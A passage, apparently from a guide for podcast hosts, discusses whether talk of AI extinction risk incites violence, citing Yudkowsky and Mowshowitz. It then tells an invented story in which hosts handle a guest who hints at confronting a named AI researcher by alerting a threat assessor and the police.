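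Yudkowsky answers that a claim doesn't become false because somebody might misuse it. If AI could kill everyone, people must be able to say so, and a rare disturbed person should not decide what everyone else may discuss. He accepts that leaders of the movement have a duty to ask their followers to stay peaceful, and says they are doing so. The campaigner who had warned companies about Kirchner adds that environmentalists have been frightened for far longer and in far greater numbers, yet "ecoterrorism" has mostly meant arson and tree spiking. He admits that opponents of abortion are a counter-example, since some bombed clinics to prevent what they saw as murder.

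Neither history settles what effect talk of extinction will have, and there are too few AI cases to help. Mowshowitz predicts that over several years most violence over AI will come from people worried about things other than extinction, such as jobs and data centres. The Indianapolis shooting fits that prediction, but it would fit many others too.

He also proposes a compromise in which campaigners stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, and stop describing violence as the inevitable result of failing to restrain them. Campaigners could still say that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and give their estimate of the odds. The rule mostly separates claims about what particular people deserve from claims about what a machine would do. It is workable for a host's own language, including introductions and titles, but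 too strict for guests because it would silence some useful predictions about violence. Nobody has tested whether milder words reduce the danger, but campaigners lose little by using them.

### A fictional booking

In this invented example, Nadia hosts a weekly AI podcast with 40,000 listeners, and Tom produces it. After protesters wreck a company's laboratory, a man called Rob posts that the company had it coming, and thousands of people like the post.

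Tom wants to book Rob, who is 23, because of the likes on his post. Nadia points out that everyone has already read it. But Rob used to label data for the company, and he can describe how he went from being proud of the work to cheering when strangers smashed the building. That is worth hearing, so they agree to limit the interview to it.

Tom rings him first. Rob says he has nobody in mind and has never thought of doing anything himself. He has slept badly since he lost the job, and he lives with his sister, who knows about the interview. Tom reads out the limits on anonymity, and Rob accepts them by email and gives his full name and address. Priya, who edits another podcast, agrees to act as second editor, and a retired police threat assessor agrees to take a call if needed.

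They record on a Tuesday. "I wouldn't have done it," Rob says, "but they brought it on themselves."

"Who did?" Nadia asks. "The night cleaner had to run out of the building. What did she bring on herself?"

Nadia's interview with Rob is a good one. Rob says he hadn't known about the cleaner. Nadia asks whether the company has stopped its work, and he admits that it reopened within a week. She tells him that she also worries about where AI is going, but that she thinks the attack was wrong and would have been wrong even if it had worked.

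Then Nadia stops the recording, and Rob says the target should have been the head of research, whom he names. She is speaking at a conference on the 14th, and he has bought a ticket.

Nadia doesn't argue with him or end the call. She asks what he wants to happen there. He wants the woman to see him. Nadia asks whether he is thinking of hurting her, and after a while he says, "I don't know." He says he has no weapon. She asks if he is thinking of hurting himself, and he says no. She reminds him of the terms he accepted, tells him she can't keep this to herself, and stays on the line until his sister gets home.

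The ticket and the date could have meant that Rob was planning to protest. Nadia is more worried that he named a woman and said "I don't know" when she gave him an easy chance to say no. She writes down his exact words and the time while Tom copies the recording and the messages. If Rob had said he was already outside the woman's house, they would have called the emergency number at once. Instead, they call the threat assessor, who tells them to call the police and the company's security team that night.

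They pass on his name and address, the woman's name, the date and his words. They also say that he mentioned no weapon, that he sounded unhappy rather than angry, and that his sister is with him, so that the officers know what to expect. They withhold the rest of the interview until they have spoken to a lawyer.

The next morning Tom says the episode is now much more interesting. Priya, who wasn't on the call and hasn't grown attached to anyone on it, refuses to let it run because the recording may be evidence and publishing it could lead people to the woman. Nadia cancels the trailer.

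Two officers visit Rob, who says he only wanted to shout something during the woman's speech. They mostly believe him, and the conference refunds his ticket. His sister emails Tom to say that Rob has seen a doctor. Rob never speaks to Nadia or Tom again.
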